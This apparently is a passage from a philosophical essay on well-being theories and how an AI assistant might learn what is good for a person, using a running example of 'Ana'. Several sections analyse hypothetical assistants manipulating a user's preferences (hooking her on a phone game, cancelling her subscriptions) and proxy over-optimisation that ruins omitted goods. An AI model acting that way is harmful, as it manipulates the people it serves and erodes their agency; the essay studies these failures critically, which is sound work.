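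He also doubts that anyone would choose this idealization to reach answers they already favoured, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He denies that only actual desires connect a person with their good. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if they tried it has no reason to find it alien, and visitors to a town happily ask locals where to eat.

This seems a good answer to the charge as it applies to information. It does not explain the other improvements idealizers often include, such as making people calmer, more consistent or better at self-control, since a person can picture an option accurately and still be agitated. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot deliver the perfect forecast, and he had argued fifteen years earlier that it cannot.

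### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. He has four objections.

People's outlooks change, so Ana has a different informed self at thirty, forty-five and sixty, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them looks arbitrary. Combining them requires a rule for trading one self's wishes against another's, and the theory does not provide one.

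Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another as it would have been. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Nobody can try all their possible first kisses, because only one can come first. The best remedy he can find is amnesia, where the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a quiet life in a village, along with a thousand others, differs greatly from having lived it. The advisor's outlook may have changed so much that she can no longer tell how good that life was.

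Going through this process might drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane might be too unlike Ana to set the standard for her.

*Better off dead.* An advisor who has known perfection might regard Ana's ordinary life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and wish her dead. That wish would show how far Ana's life falls below the advisor's, not that it is bad for Ana.

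The root of these objections may be Sobel's point, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations an idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If so, a person's ignorance and narrowness are part of why they care about some things more than others, and idealization would be a problem even if full information were easy to get.

Rosati (1995) raises a related problem about choosing between lives that would make us into different people. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) separates two objections, the first of which is about authority. To understand how much Ana hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults, the advisor needs empathy. If Ana has none, the empathetic advisor's wishes may not move her, as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. The theory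 then loses the connection to a person's motives that made it attractive.

Rosati's second objection is that no such advisor is possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to have, and each life can be appreciated only by a certain kind of person. To fully appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled character from which to prefer either life.

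Norlin thinks this is a problem for the idea of an Ideal Advisor but doesn't prove her impossible. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. A theory that asks what Ana would want if she knew everything *she is capable of* knowing might avoid them, and Rosati herself speaks of what people care about when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the objection about authority by counting a person's ideals among their motives. If Ana would like to be more empathetic, she has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic advisor, but the reply gives her no reason if she lacks that ideal.

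Limiting the advisor's information seems the better solution. But Sobel's perfect forecast justified idealizing because it removed every mistake about what an option is like, and an advisor with limited information will still make some of those mistakes. Someone therefore has to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Extrapolated volition for one person

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a highly capable AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Apart from the question of how to combine different people's volitions, the proposal resembles an Ideal Advisor theory. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains extrapolation with a simple case. A friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that instead, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was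 no orange juice. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by imagining what they would decide with better information.

The proposal extends this in three directions:

- *More knowledge* of facts and of what will follow from each option. This is the lemonade case.
- *More arguments*, with time to assess them. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
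- *More self-knowledge*, and to some degree more self-control. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might drop the idea on seeing how much of it came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

Yudkowsky wanted a description that a computer could at least approximate. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Suppose Ana reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The original model predicts that she will drink it, while the corrected model predicts that she would choose water instead. Marklund and Van Roy also try to separate values from beliefs, using comparisons between trajectories, and their method needed thousands of choices in a very small world. The other two directions are harder still,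 because the AI must predict how Ana would respond to arguments she has not yet heard.

Arbital presents extrapolated volition as an account of what is *right*, whereas Brandt and Railton are concerned with what is good for a person. The structure is similar, but in the Arbital account, what is right for you to do depends on the result of extrapolating your mind as it actually is, not on the minds you might have had instead. This matters for any system able to influence people. If a pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds, taking it would not make murder right.

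An assistant that used this idea to work out what is good for Ana would gain nothing by changing what she wants, because its target depends on her mind before the change. But this protection lasts only if the assistant does not keep updating its starting point. If it extrapolates her desires again each January, then in December it has a reason to give her desires that will be easy to satisfy. If it extrapolates them only once, when she is thirty, it will still be acting on the result when she is fifty. That single extrapolation might include a wish that her later views should count too, but then much depends on how well the assistant recognizes a change of mind that it did not cause.

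### Using idealization as a source of evidence

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections defeat extrapolated volition for one person. They argue that extrapolation should be judged by a different standard from Ideal Advisor theories. An Ideal Advisor theory is meant to define what is good for someone, so it has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation is meant to help an AI find out what is good for someone, and it can be useful for that without being perfect.

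They test this on a model inspired by Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of Ana, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament. The members vote on what would be best for the actual Ana and can trade votes.

The parliament provides a way to combine the voices, but this only partly answers the objection that there are too many, because the result can depend on the parliament's rules. Suppose three versions of Ana rank three careers.

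| Version of Ana | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated from age 30 | Soloist | Teacher | Carpenter |
| Extrapolated from age 45 | Teacher | Carpenter | Soloist |
| Extrapolated from age 60 | Carpenter | Soloist | Teacher |

Soloist beats teacher by two votes to one, teacher beats carpenter, and carpenter beats soloist. If the parliament first compares soloist with teacher and then puts the winner against carpenter, Ana should become a carpenter. If it starts with teacher and carpenter, she should become a soloist. Trading might break the cycle, since a member who cares a lot about one vote could give up another, but this helps only if the rules for trading are not arbitrary too.

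No member of the parliament lives more than one life, so none needs the amnesia that Sobel proposed. But the difficulty that amnesia was meant to solve remains. If some lives can be judged only from the inside, no member can compare the soloist's life with the carpenter's. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this and hope that the members together know enough.

The objection about madness also applies to how members are chosen. If most of Ana's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. Someone has to decide which versions of Ana are fit to serve, and to do so they will need their own view of what makes a sound judge of her life.

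Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament may have no answer to the advisor who thinks Ana better off dead. Yudkowsky suggests one. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. These judgements are inconsistent, so any extrapolation that produces consistent preferences has to convert them into judgements of the outcomes themselves. The resulting advisor would no longer experience Ana's life as a terrible fall from its own. This removes the bias if loss aversion causes it. But an advisor could also find ordinary life worthless because its standards had changed, and correcting for gains and losses would not change that judgement.

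So the epistemic defence works best against objections that demand a perfect procedure. Its drawback is that if the parliament's verdict does not define what is good for Ana, something else must, and the designers need some idea of what that is before they can tell whether the parliament is accurate enough. Enoch's comparison with the watch applies here without the difficulties that Sobel found in it, because Muehlhauser and Williamson do treat the procedure as an instrument.

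### Nothing privileges one procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been sympathetic to the view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. He worries that there are many ways to idealize a person, that these may lead to different values, and that nothing makes any one way the correct one.

The problem would not arise for a machine with a goal written in a known place in its code, because one could make the machine better informed and then check that the goal was still there. People's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods. Idealization is supposed to produce a clear set of values from this mixture, but there is nothing to check the result against.

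Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealized self has read the novel, he should value being an egoist. He now regards the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had shown him something important. Whether his idealization should include the novel isn't a question of fact that more information could settle.

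Full information is the natural candidate for a procedure chosen without consulting anybody's attitudes, but the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up wanting. Full information also does not determine how much weight someone should give a firm intuition when it conflicts with an elegant principle. And a being that knew everything would be nothing like a well-travelled Ana. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons no human can understand. He would rather create happy puppies, but he cannot tell whether that would be a terrible mistake or whether this other version of him has become an alien.

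Letting people choose their own procedure avoids imposing one on them. But Ana may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about her career. She may also favour a procedure that would keep her from correcting her present errors. And it is unclear why her wishes about her desires should overrule the desires themselves, when both are just things she wants.

If we instead define the right procedure as the one she would choose if she were idealized, the definition is circular unless we already know how to idealize her. Requiring that people who have undergone a procedure approve of it doesn't help either, because brainwashing can meet this requirement. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would be glad that it had happened.

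These difficulties may matter less in practice than in theory. Carlsmith notes that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. An assistant could likewise rely on the conclusions that many reasonable procedures share. Every sensible way of idealizing Ana, for example, will have her choose water over bleach. But her informed selves may well disagree about whether she should give up music to care for her father, and if they do, the assistant has no further fact to discover. Carlsmith thinks that a person in this position must choose which of their possible selves to trust, and that this choice partly creates their values. If he is right, an assistant that chose for Ana would be taking over a choice that was hers to make, however accurately it had modelled her.

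### Choices and later judgements

This matters to a designer because there is evidence that people's choices often differ from what they would think on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, bring together research from psychology and economics on how preferences vary. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then take the smaller one when it is within reach. After a difficult choice, they tend to value the option they chose more and the rejected one less. The second effect is a problem for any learner that asks people afterwards whether they chose well, because having chosen an option can raise their rating of it.

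Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence from systems that select what people see. In a randomized study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook consumed less news, became less polarized, and reported greater well-being. Research on recommender systems found that they made users' consumption more alike without making users more satisfied. Someone who opens an application every day gives a learner hundreds of choices in its favour, but may still be better off without it. The Facebook result is an average over many people and rests on how they felt rather than on a considered judgement about the application. It shows that use is a poor measure of benefit, but it does not show which measure a designer should use instead.

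Kanwal and Tran's earlier research bears more directly on idealization. They found that students' preferences about their education partly depended on mistaken folk theories, and that the preferences changed when the researchers corrected the mistakes. When corrections are this modest, we can observe informed desires. An assistant can tell Ana a relevant fact and see whether she still wants the same thing.

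It must be careful how it tells her, though. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Collecting feedback after people have seen a simulated outcome, as RLHS does, corrects some false expectations, but it does not reveal an already existing, fixed set of reflective preferences.

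### Preferences that the system changes

Idealization usually means working out what a person would want if they were better informed. This assumes that the person's desires were formed before the system began, but an assistant that talks to Ana every day for ten years will have helped to form the desires it is trying to serve.

In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this situation formally as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function stays the same while the world changes. In their model, a variable $\theta_t$ describes what the person values at time $t$, and it is part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can change it. According to Kanwal and Tran, the model shows that familiar training methods each favour the person's values at a different time. Ana's case shows how much this matters, since her assistant could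 revive her lost interest in music with a month of playlists.

| Method | Whose preferences count | What follows for the plan to revive her interest |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from demonstrations | Ana early on, when she gave the demonstrations | Leave her alone, if she had already lost interest |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Ana later, looking back on the interaction | Go ahead, if she will be glad afterwards |
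| Recommender systems | Ana at this moment, judged by her engagement | Drop it, because the playlists annoy her |

None of these methods was designed as a theory of whose judgement matters, and each tends to fail in its own way. Counting people's early preferences can lock them into those preferences, while counting their later ones rewards a system for changing people so that they approve of it. The assistant does this when it replaces Ana's desire to play in an orchestra with a desire for a phone game.

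Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which a policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every reward function in the model. With the scores used earlier, leaving Ana to her films for a year is worth 2,920 whether or not she cares about music. The plan to revive her interest is worth 3,500 by the standards of the Ana who cares, but only 150 by those of the Ana who doesn't, for whom an evening of playing is worth nothing, so the rule forbids it. If the assistant found her better films, worth 9 an evening, the year would be worth 3,285 by both standards and the rule would allow it.

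The rule prevents manipulation, but it also forbids most of what teachers and friends do. Even if Ana asked the assistant to revive her interest, her indifferent self could still veto it. The rule always permits doing nothing, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in realistic cases it would often recommend only that.

Their own proposal is to accept that systems will influence people's preferences and to limit how they do it. They want a system to improve people's well-being, which they take to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. It must do so within five constraints:

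- It should not set a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another.
- The person, judging by their preferences at the end of the period, should endorse how things went.
- It should not move their preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
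- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The final Ana thus judges the outcome, but the constraint on influence keeps the assistant from simply manufacturing a final Ana who approves. The proposal measures that influence by comparing her expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under the baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

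where $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a budget for total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is the most that the assistant may shift her preferences at any one time.

The formulas do not quite match these aims. Suppose Ana's interest in music has a score from 0 to 10, and the distance is the difference between two scores. A craze that raises her interest by 5 points for ten days uses up 50 points of the budget. A lasting increase of half a point uses up 182.5 in a year, so a small permanent change can use more of the budget than a large brief one. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ measures how far Ana is from the baseline, so the limit rules out a large change even if it takes twenty years. The formula also compares averages. If Ana's interest would otherwise have been 5, a policy equally likely to leave her obsessed with music, at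 10, or indifferent to it, at 0, would count as no influence at all.

One could repair these faults by comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages, and by measuring change from one week to the next. Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a sketch and leave the distances, limits and baseline for others to choose. They have not tested it on a working system.

The choice of baseline is the hardest of these to repair because it determines which effects on a person count as influence. Amartya Sen worried that people in oppressive marriages may adapt their preferences and learn to want very little. If the baseline is what would happen without the assistant, the marriage's effect on a wife's desires doesn't count as influence, while any encouragement the assistant gives her to want more counts against its budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline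 is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, and that protecting their agency may then require intervention.

Idealization helps some people in her position. If she wants little because she believes that nothing better is possible, Brandt's procedure would correct the belief, and she might come to want more. But if years of resignation have changed what she is able to want, her modest desires may survive the therapy even when she knows the facts, and they would then count as rational. Railton's advisor has a better chance of recommending something else, because the advisor knows vividly what an independent life would be like. But to know that, the advisor may need hopes and a sense of her own worth that the actual woman has lost. This raises Rosati's question, since the woman may not care what such a person wants for her. An assistant could instead use as its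 baseline the desires she would have had if nobody had mistreated her. But if she has lived this way since childhood, the assistant would have to guess what she would want after an almost entirely different life.

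## Fixed lists of goods, and theories that mix goods with attitudes

An assistant that works from a list of goods does not have to guess what a woman mistreated in her marriage would have wanted if her life had been different. If health, friendship and some say over one's own affairs are good for people whether or not they want them, her marriage is bad for her because it denies her these things, even if she has learned to want little. The assistant still has to guess what belongs on the list and how much each item counts.

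### What the lists are lists of

Some philosophers have listed things that are good absolutely, others things that are good for people. Many of the same words appear in both.

| Author | Items | In what sense they are good |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (1903) | Above all, the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects | Absolutely |
| W. D. Ross (1930) | Virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allotment of pleasure to the virtuous | Absolutely |
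| John Finnis (1980) | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | For people |
| Derek Parfit (1984) | For example moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty | For people |
| Martha Nussbaum (2000) | Ten capabilities, including life, bodily health, play, affiliation with others, and control over one's environment | For people, as things they must be able to do or be |

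Frankena's much longer list belongs with Moore's and Ross's.

The same words can describe what is good absolutely or what is good for a person, and the difference matters in practice. Suppose the town has one practice room, free for one hour, and Ana's neighbour plays better than she does. If music is good absolutely, the neighbour should have the room, because the music will be more beautiful and it doesn't matter who makes it. If making music is good for whoever makes it, the system has to compare how much each of them would benefit from the hour, and Ana may benefit more. Ross's last item, like the just distribution on Frankena's list, doesn't belong on a list of what is good for a person.

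Nussbaum's list consists of opportunities, which gives a learner another kind of target. Someone who fasts for religious reasons but has plenty of food has the capability to be well nourished, while someone starving for lack of food does not. She offers the list as an account of what governments owe every citizen, not as a complete theory of well-being. An assistant that adopted it would make sure Ana could play, but would not count it as a failure if she watched films instead. It would have to learn what she could have done on a given evening, which is hard to infer from a record of what she did.

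### A list and the reason for it

Roger Crisp distinguishes *enumerative* theories of well-being, which say which things are good for people, from *explanatory* theories, which say what makes those things good. Two people can agree about which things are good and disagree about why. A desire theorist who found that everyone wanted friendship and knowledge could give the same list as Finnis, but would say that the items are good for people because people want them. A perfectionist would say that they are good because they develop characteristic human capacities.

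The explanation of why something is good matters when a learner meets a case that its list doesn't cover. Doualy mastered medieval Japanese history without ever finding it interesting. If knowledge is good because people want it, she is an exception and gained nothing, but if it is good because it develops the mind, she gained something. A bare list that includes "knowledge" implies that she benefited but doesn't explain why. It also can't help a system decide whether something new, such as long conversations with a chatbot, should count as friendship.

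### The case for lists

Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they seemed to feel no anger about it. Theories based on actual or informed desires may fail to explain what was wrong with their situation, as they may with an oppressive marriage. Nussbaum's list includes being able to be healthy, so it implies that their situation was bad whatever they desired.

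Lists also remove one reason for a system to tamper with people's desires. Replacing Ana's desire to play in an orchestra with a desire for a phone game would improve her life on some versions of the desire theory, but would make it worse on a list that includes musical achievement and not phone games. The list does not count what she wants, so giving her new desires cannot raise her score.

This protection is limited. A list gives a system no reason to create desires that are easy to satisfy, but it can still give the system a reason to change desires as a means to the goods on the list. If Ana plays only when she feels like it, an assistant whose goal is to get her to play has a reason to make her feel like playing.

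### Alienation, membership and weights

The usual complaint about fixed lists is that they allow a life to count as full of goods that do not appeal to the person living it, which violates the resonance constraint. Ira's friendships would still count as good for him, even though he got nothing he wanted from them.

Some list theorists accept this. They can say that friendship would still have been good for Maria von Herbert, even though she found nothing attractive. In a more conciliatory reply from 2013, Guy Fletcher extends his point about friendship to a whole list of goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argues that nobody can have any of these without some favourable attitude. For example, someone who reaches a goal they never cared about has not achieved much. If Fletcher is right, Ira never had the good of friendship.

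The reply works because Fletcher's list leaves out goods that a person can have without caring about them. Knowledge isn't on the list, and a person can know a great deal about medieval Japan without liking any of it. Health is similar, since a person can have an excellent heart and be indifferent to it. Anyone who wants to include knowledge or health must either accept some alienation or add a separate condition that the person cares about them. Also, the attitude that a good involves may not be an attitude towards that good. Ira might have been fond of a friend and still wished he had no friendships to keep up.

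Critics also ask why these items are on the list and not others. Finnis includes religion and leaves out pleasure, while Parfit mentions parenthood, which Ross does not. One reply is that every theory leaves something unexplained. A hedonist has a one-item list, and no deeper reason for including pleasure but not knowledge. That is a fair reply to hedonists, but one unexplained item is still better than seven if both theories fit the cases equally well. Perfectionists can explain more because they derive their list from an account of human nature, but they then have to say why developing human nature is good for the person who does it.

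The trouble over weights is worse for a value learner than for a philosopher. Suppose Ana can spend Saturday practising or helping a friend move house. Ross thought virtue belongs to a higher order of value than pleasure, so no amount of pleasure can make up for a loss of virtue. Finnis holds that no basic good is more fundamental than another and that they have no common measure, so either choice could be reasonable. Nussbaum sets a minimum for each capability and denies that a surplus of one can make up for a shortfall in another, so Ana's choice would depend on whether either good was below its minimum. A reward function can't represent Finnis's view, because it has to put a number on both Saturdays, which makes them comparable.

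A list theorist may reply that the goods are only roughly comparable, so any exact set of weights would be false. Laukkonen and colleagues give this some support by noting that the dimensions of flourishing trade off differently across cultures, social positions and stages of life. But if the list theorist is right, no single set of weights could be built into a system permanently. This is less of a problem for a desire theory, because its weights come from the strength of the person's own desires, provided that somebody can measure it.

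### Making each good conditional on engagement

Parfit ended his discussion of well-being by suggesting a way to combine the rival theories. He thought that pleasure without worthwhile activity might have little value, as might worthwhile activity that doesn't interest the person doing it. A person's good might then consist in having knowledge, love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting it. Robert Adams later proposed that a person's good consists in enjoying what is excellent, and Shelly Kagan explored the similar view that well-being is enjoying the good.

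Hybrid theories make the value of each item on the list conditional on the person's engagement with it. A hybrid theorist can therefore agree that Ira's friendships did him no good, which a list theorist cannot. Hybrid theorists also reject the subjectivist's view that engagement is enough, so they hold that the man who counts blades of grass gets little or nothing from it.

Hybrid theories differ over how much engagement is needed. One version treats it as a switch, so that any real interest in playing gives Ana its full value. Another makes the benefit proportional:

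$$\text{benefit} = w \times e$$

where $w$ is how worthwhile the thing is and $e$ is the person's engagement with it, from 0 to 1. The proportional version is easier to believe, because a switch would make a flicker of interest as good for her as a passion. It also requires a learner to estimate two quantities, and errors in them multiply. If the assistant overestimates both by 20%, it overestimates the benefit by 44%.

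### Ana's year under three theories

Suppose playing the violin has a worth of 8, watching a film 3 and playing a phone game 0. Ana's engagement with films is always 0.6. On the desire theory, an evening's score is 10 times her engagement, which is taken as a measure of how strongly she wants what she is doing. On the list theory, the score is the activity's worth, and on the hybrid theory it is worth multiplied by engagement.

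| Evening | Desire theory | List | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing, while she loves music | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Playing, with no interest in music | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Watching a film | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| The phone game, once she is hooked | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As long as she loves music and has no craving for the game, all three theories recommend playing.

Now suppose she has lost interest in music, and the assistant is considering four plans for the next year. It can leave her to her films. It can revive her interest in music or hook her on the game, but either plan would ruin 30 evenings, which would score zero. Or it can pressure her into playing music every evening although she doesn't care about it, perhaps by cancelling her film subscriptions.

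| Plan | Desire theory | List | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her to her films | 2,190 | 1,095 | 657 |
| Revive her interest in music | 3,350 | 2,680 | 2,680 |
| Hook her on the phone game | 3,350 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure her into playing | 0 | 2,920 | 0 |

The desire theory does not distinguish between reviving a great love and creating a craving. The fixed list rules out creating the craving, but it ranks a year of playing scales without joy above the other plans. The hybrid theory avoids both mistakes. It also gives a much stronger reason to revive her interest than the desire theory does, because under the hybrid theory the revival makes her year four times as valuable.

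Whether that is a merit depends on how one reads the condition. The table treats playing-while-engaged as a good to be produced, which is the whole reading of conditional value. On the conditional reading, the assistant should score each plan by the interests Ana would have if it left her alone. Reviving her interest and the phone game then both score 0 on the desire theory and the hybrid, so under either theory the assistant should leave her to her films. The list's scores stay the same because they don't depend on her interests. This method therefore protects her from manipulation under the other two theories, but not from pressure under the list.

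Fletcher's reply would help here, because if achievement requires caring about the goal, an evening of forced scale practice is worth far less than 8. But a list that puts such a requirement on every item is very hard to distinguish from a hybrid theory.

The hybrid theory has its own problem, shown in the last row of the first table. Ana enjoys the phone game, and it seems harsh to say that she gets nothing from it. A hybrid theorist can put pleasure on the list, so that every enjoyable activity adds a benefit of $p$ times her engagement. A small $p$ changes little, but once $p$ exceeds about 5.7, hooking her on the game is again better than leaving her to her films. Counting harmless fun as a good therefore gives the assistant a reason to create it again, unless $p$ is low or the assistant uses the conditional reading.

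### Does a list license paternalism?

The plan to pressure Ana illustrates the charge that lists are paternalistic. List theorists reply that a claim about what is good for someone is not a claim about what anyone may do to them. One can believe both that playing would be good for Ana and that nobody has the right to cancel her subscriptions. This is a good reply for a person who holds the theory, but it is less reassuring about a system whose only instruction is to maximise the score, because that instruction includes no separate constraint about rights.

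Another reply adds autonomy to the list. In the example, films then become the better plan only if the loss of autonomy from pressure takes more than 5 points an evening from Ana's good. If the loss is 4 points, the assistant should still cancel the subscriptions, and if playing were worth 12 points instead of 8, even a loss of 8 would not be enough. Anyone who thinks Ana's right to decide how she spends her evenings does not depend on this calculation will want a rule against pressure that the system cannot trade off against other goods. Nussbaum's focus on capabilities supports a different reply. If the good is being able to play, pressure adds nothing to it, and cancelling the subscriptions takes away other things Ana was able to do.

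### When the list leaves something out

A system that relies on a fixed list of goods needs every important good to be on it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what can happen if one is missing.

Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can. In their example, the four attributes are a platform's advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

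The same numbers can be applied to a person. Suppose the four attributes are Ana's achievement, knowledge, friendship and rest, which start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Her assistant's list contains only achievement and knowledge. Suppose the assistant raises both equally and takes the time equally from friendship and rest.

| Stage | Achievement | Knowledge | Friendship | Rest | Proxy | True total |
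|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the assistant helps her a great deal, because she had neglected the goods on its list. At the halfway point her life is as good as it can be. After that the proxy keeps rising, but her life gets worse, and she ends up worse off than she started.

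The first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If Ana had any rest left, the assistant could convert a little of it into achievement and raise the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

In the example the damage is limited because no attribute can fall below 0. The second theorem covers cases in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually push the person below it, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out, and for every method of optimising it, if and only if changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, one way to meet this condition is for returns to diminish steadily,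 so that as an attribute grows, each further unit adds less utility for the resources it uses.

The theorem still applies to a longer list if any good is missing, but it doesn't cover a complete list with bad weights. If Ana's assistant had all four goods on its list but gave achievement and knowledge twice the weight of friendship and rest, it would end at about 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2. Her total would be 19, or 5% below the best possible. Leaving two goods out would put it 29% below. At least in this example, including every good matters far more than getting the weights right.

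The result also depends on the robot pursuing one fixed proxy to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two alternatives. If the robot can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, every gain by a suitable proxy is a real gain. The person can also revise the proxy frequently, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This brings steady improvement for a while, as long as the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. But if the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted good for a trivial gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

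Later work has found the same rise and fall in language models. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a large one that stood in for human judgement. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the language model's score from the large one first rose and then fell. The small reward models were imperfect copies and did not omit named attributes, so the experiment supports the general pattern but does not test the theorem. Like the theorem, the 2026 catastrophe result by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy concerns fixed objectives.

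### Scoring language models against a list

Researchers have begun to use lists of human goods to grade AI systems. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions about seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Their list comes mainly from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who chose domains that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake. These criteria explain what belongs on the list by appealing to attitudes, but the attitudes are those of people in general, so the list can still count something as good for someone who doesn't want it.

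Two of the seven dimensions, financial stability and faith, do not meet VanderWeele's own standard. He added financial stability because it helps people keep the other goods, and Hilliard and colleagues agree that it is not an end in itself, so the benchmark scores at least one means alongside the ends. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues, several of whom work for the technology company Gloo, added faith as a seventh dimension, citing research on churchgoers and the central place of religion in many people's lives.

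About 69% of the questions have a fixed right answer, going by the paper's breakdown, and many come from existing examinations. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations. Another language model, playing an expert in each dimension, grades that advice with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable. The graders also look for relevance to other dimensions, so an answer about retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family can earn credit for relationships. Each dimension thus has three scores, for right answers, for advice on its own questions and for relevant advice elsewhere. The benchmark takes their geometric mean, and then takes the geometric mean of the seven results:

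$$\text{overall} = (d_1 \times d_2 \times \cdots \times d_7)^{1/7}$$

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 44. No model reached 90, the threshold for strong alignment, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Average scores ranged from 81 for finances to 35 for faith.

The geometric mean is meant to stop a model from making up for a bad dimension with a good one. It counts equal percentage changes equally, so a point is worth more on a dimension where the model scores lower. o3 scored 43 for faith and 88 for finances, so 4.3 more points for faith would have raised its overall score as much as 8.8 more for finances. Nothing in the theory of flourishing supports that trade-off. If a system applied the formula to people's lives, a contented atheist who scored 0 for faith would score 0 overall.

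The formula also produces some strange results for models. GPT-4o mini received 34 for character, one of the lowest scores in the table, although the graders gave its advice on questions of character 85 and its advice on other questions 82. It answered only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which asked which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. Its low score reflects its performance on that test more than how it would affect anyone's character.

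In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the questions to 807 and scored 20 newer and older models twice, once with general grading criteria and once with Christian ones. They changed only the criteria, keeping the same questions, seven dimensions and formula. The average score fell from 78 under the general criteria to 61 under the Christian ones.

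| Dimension | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |

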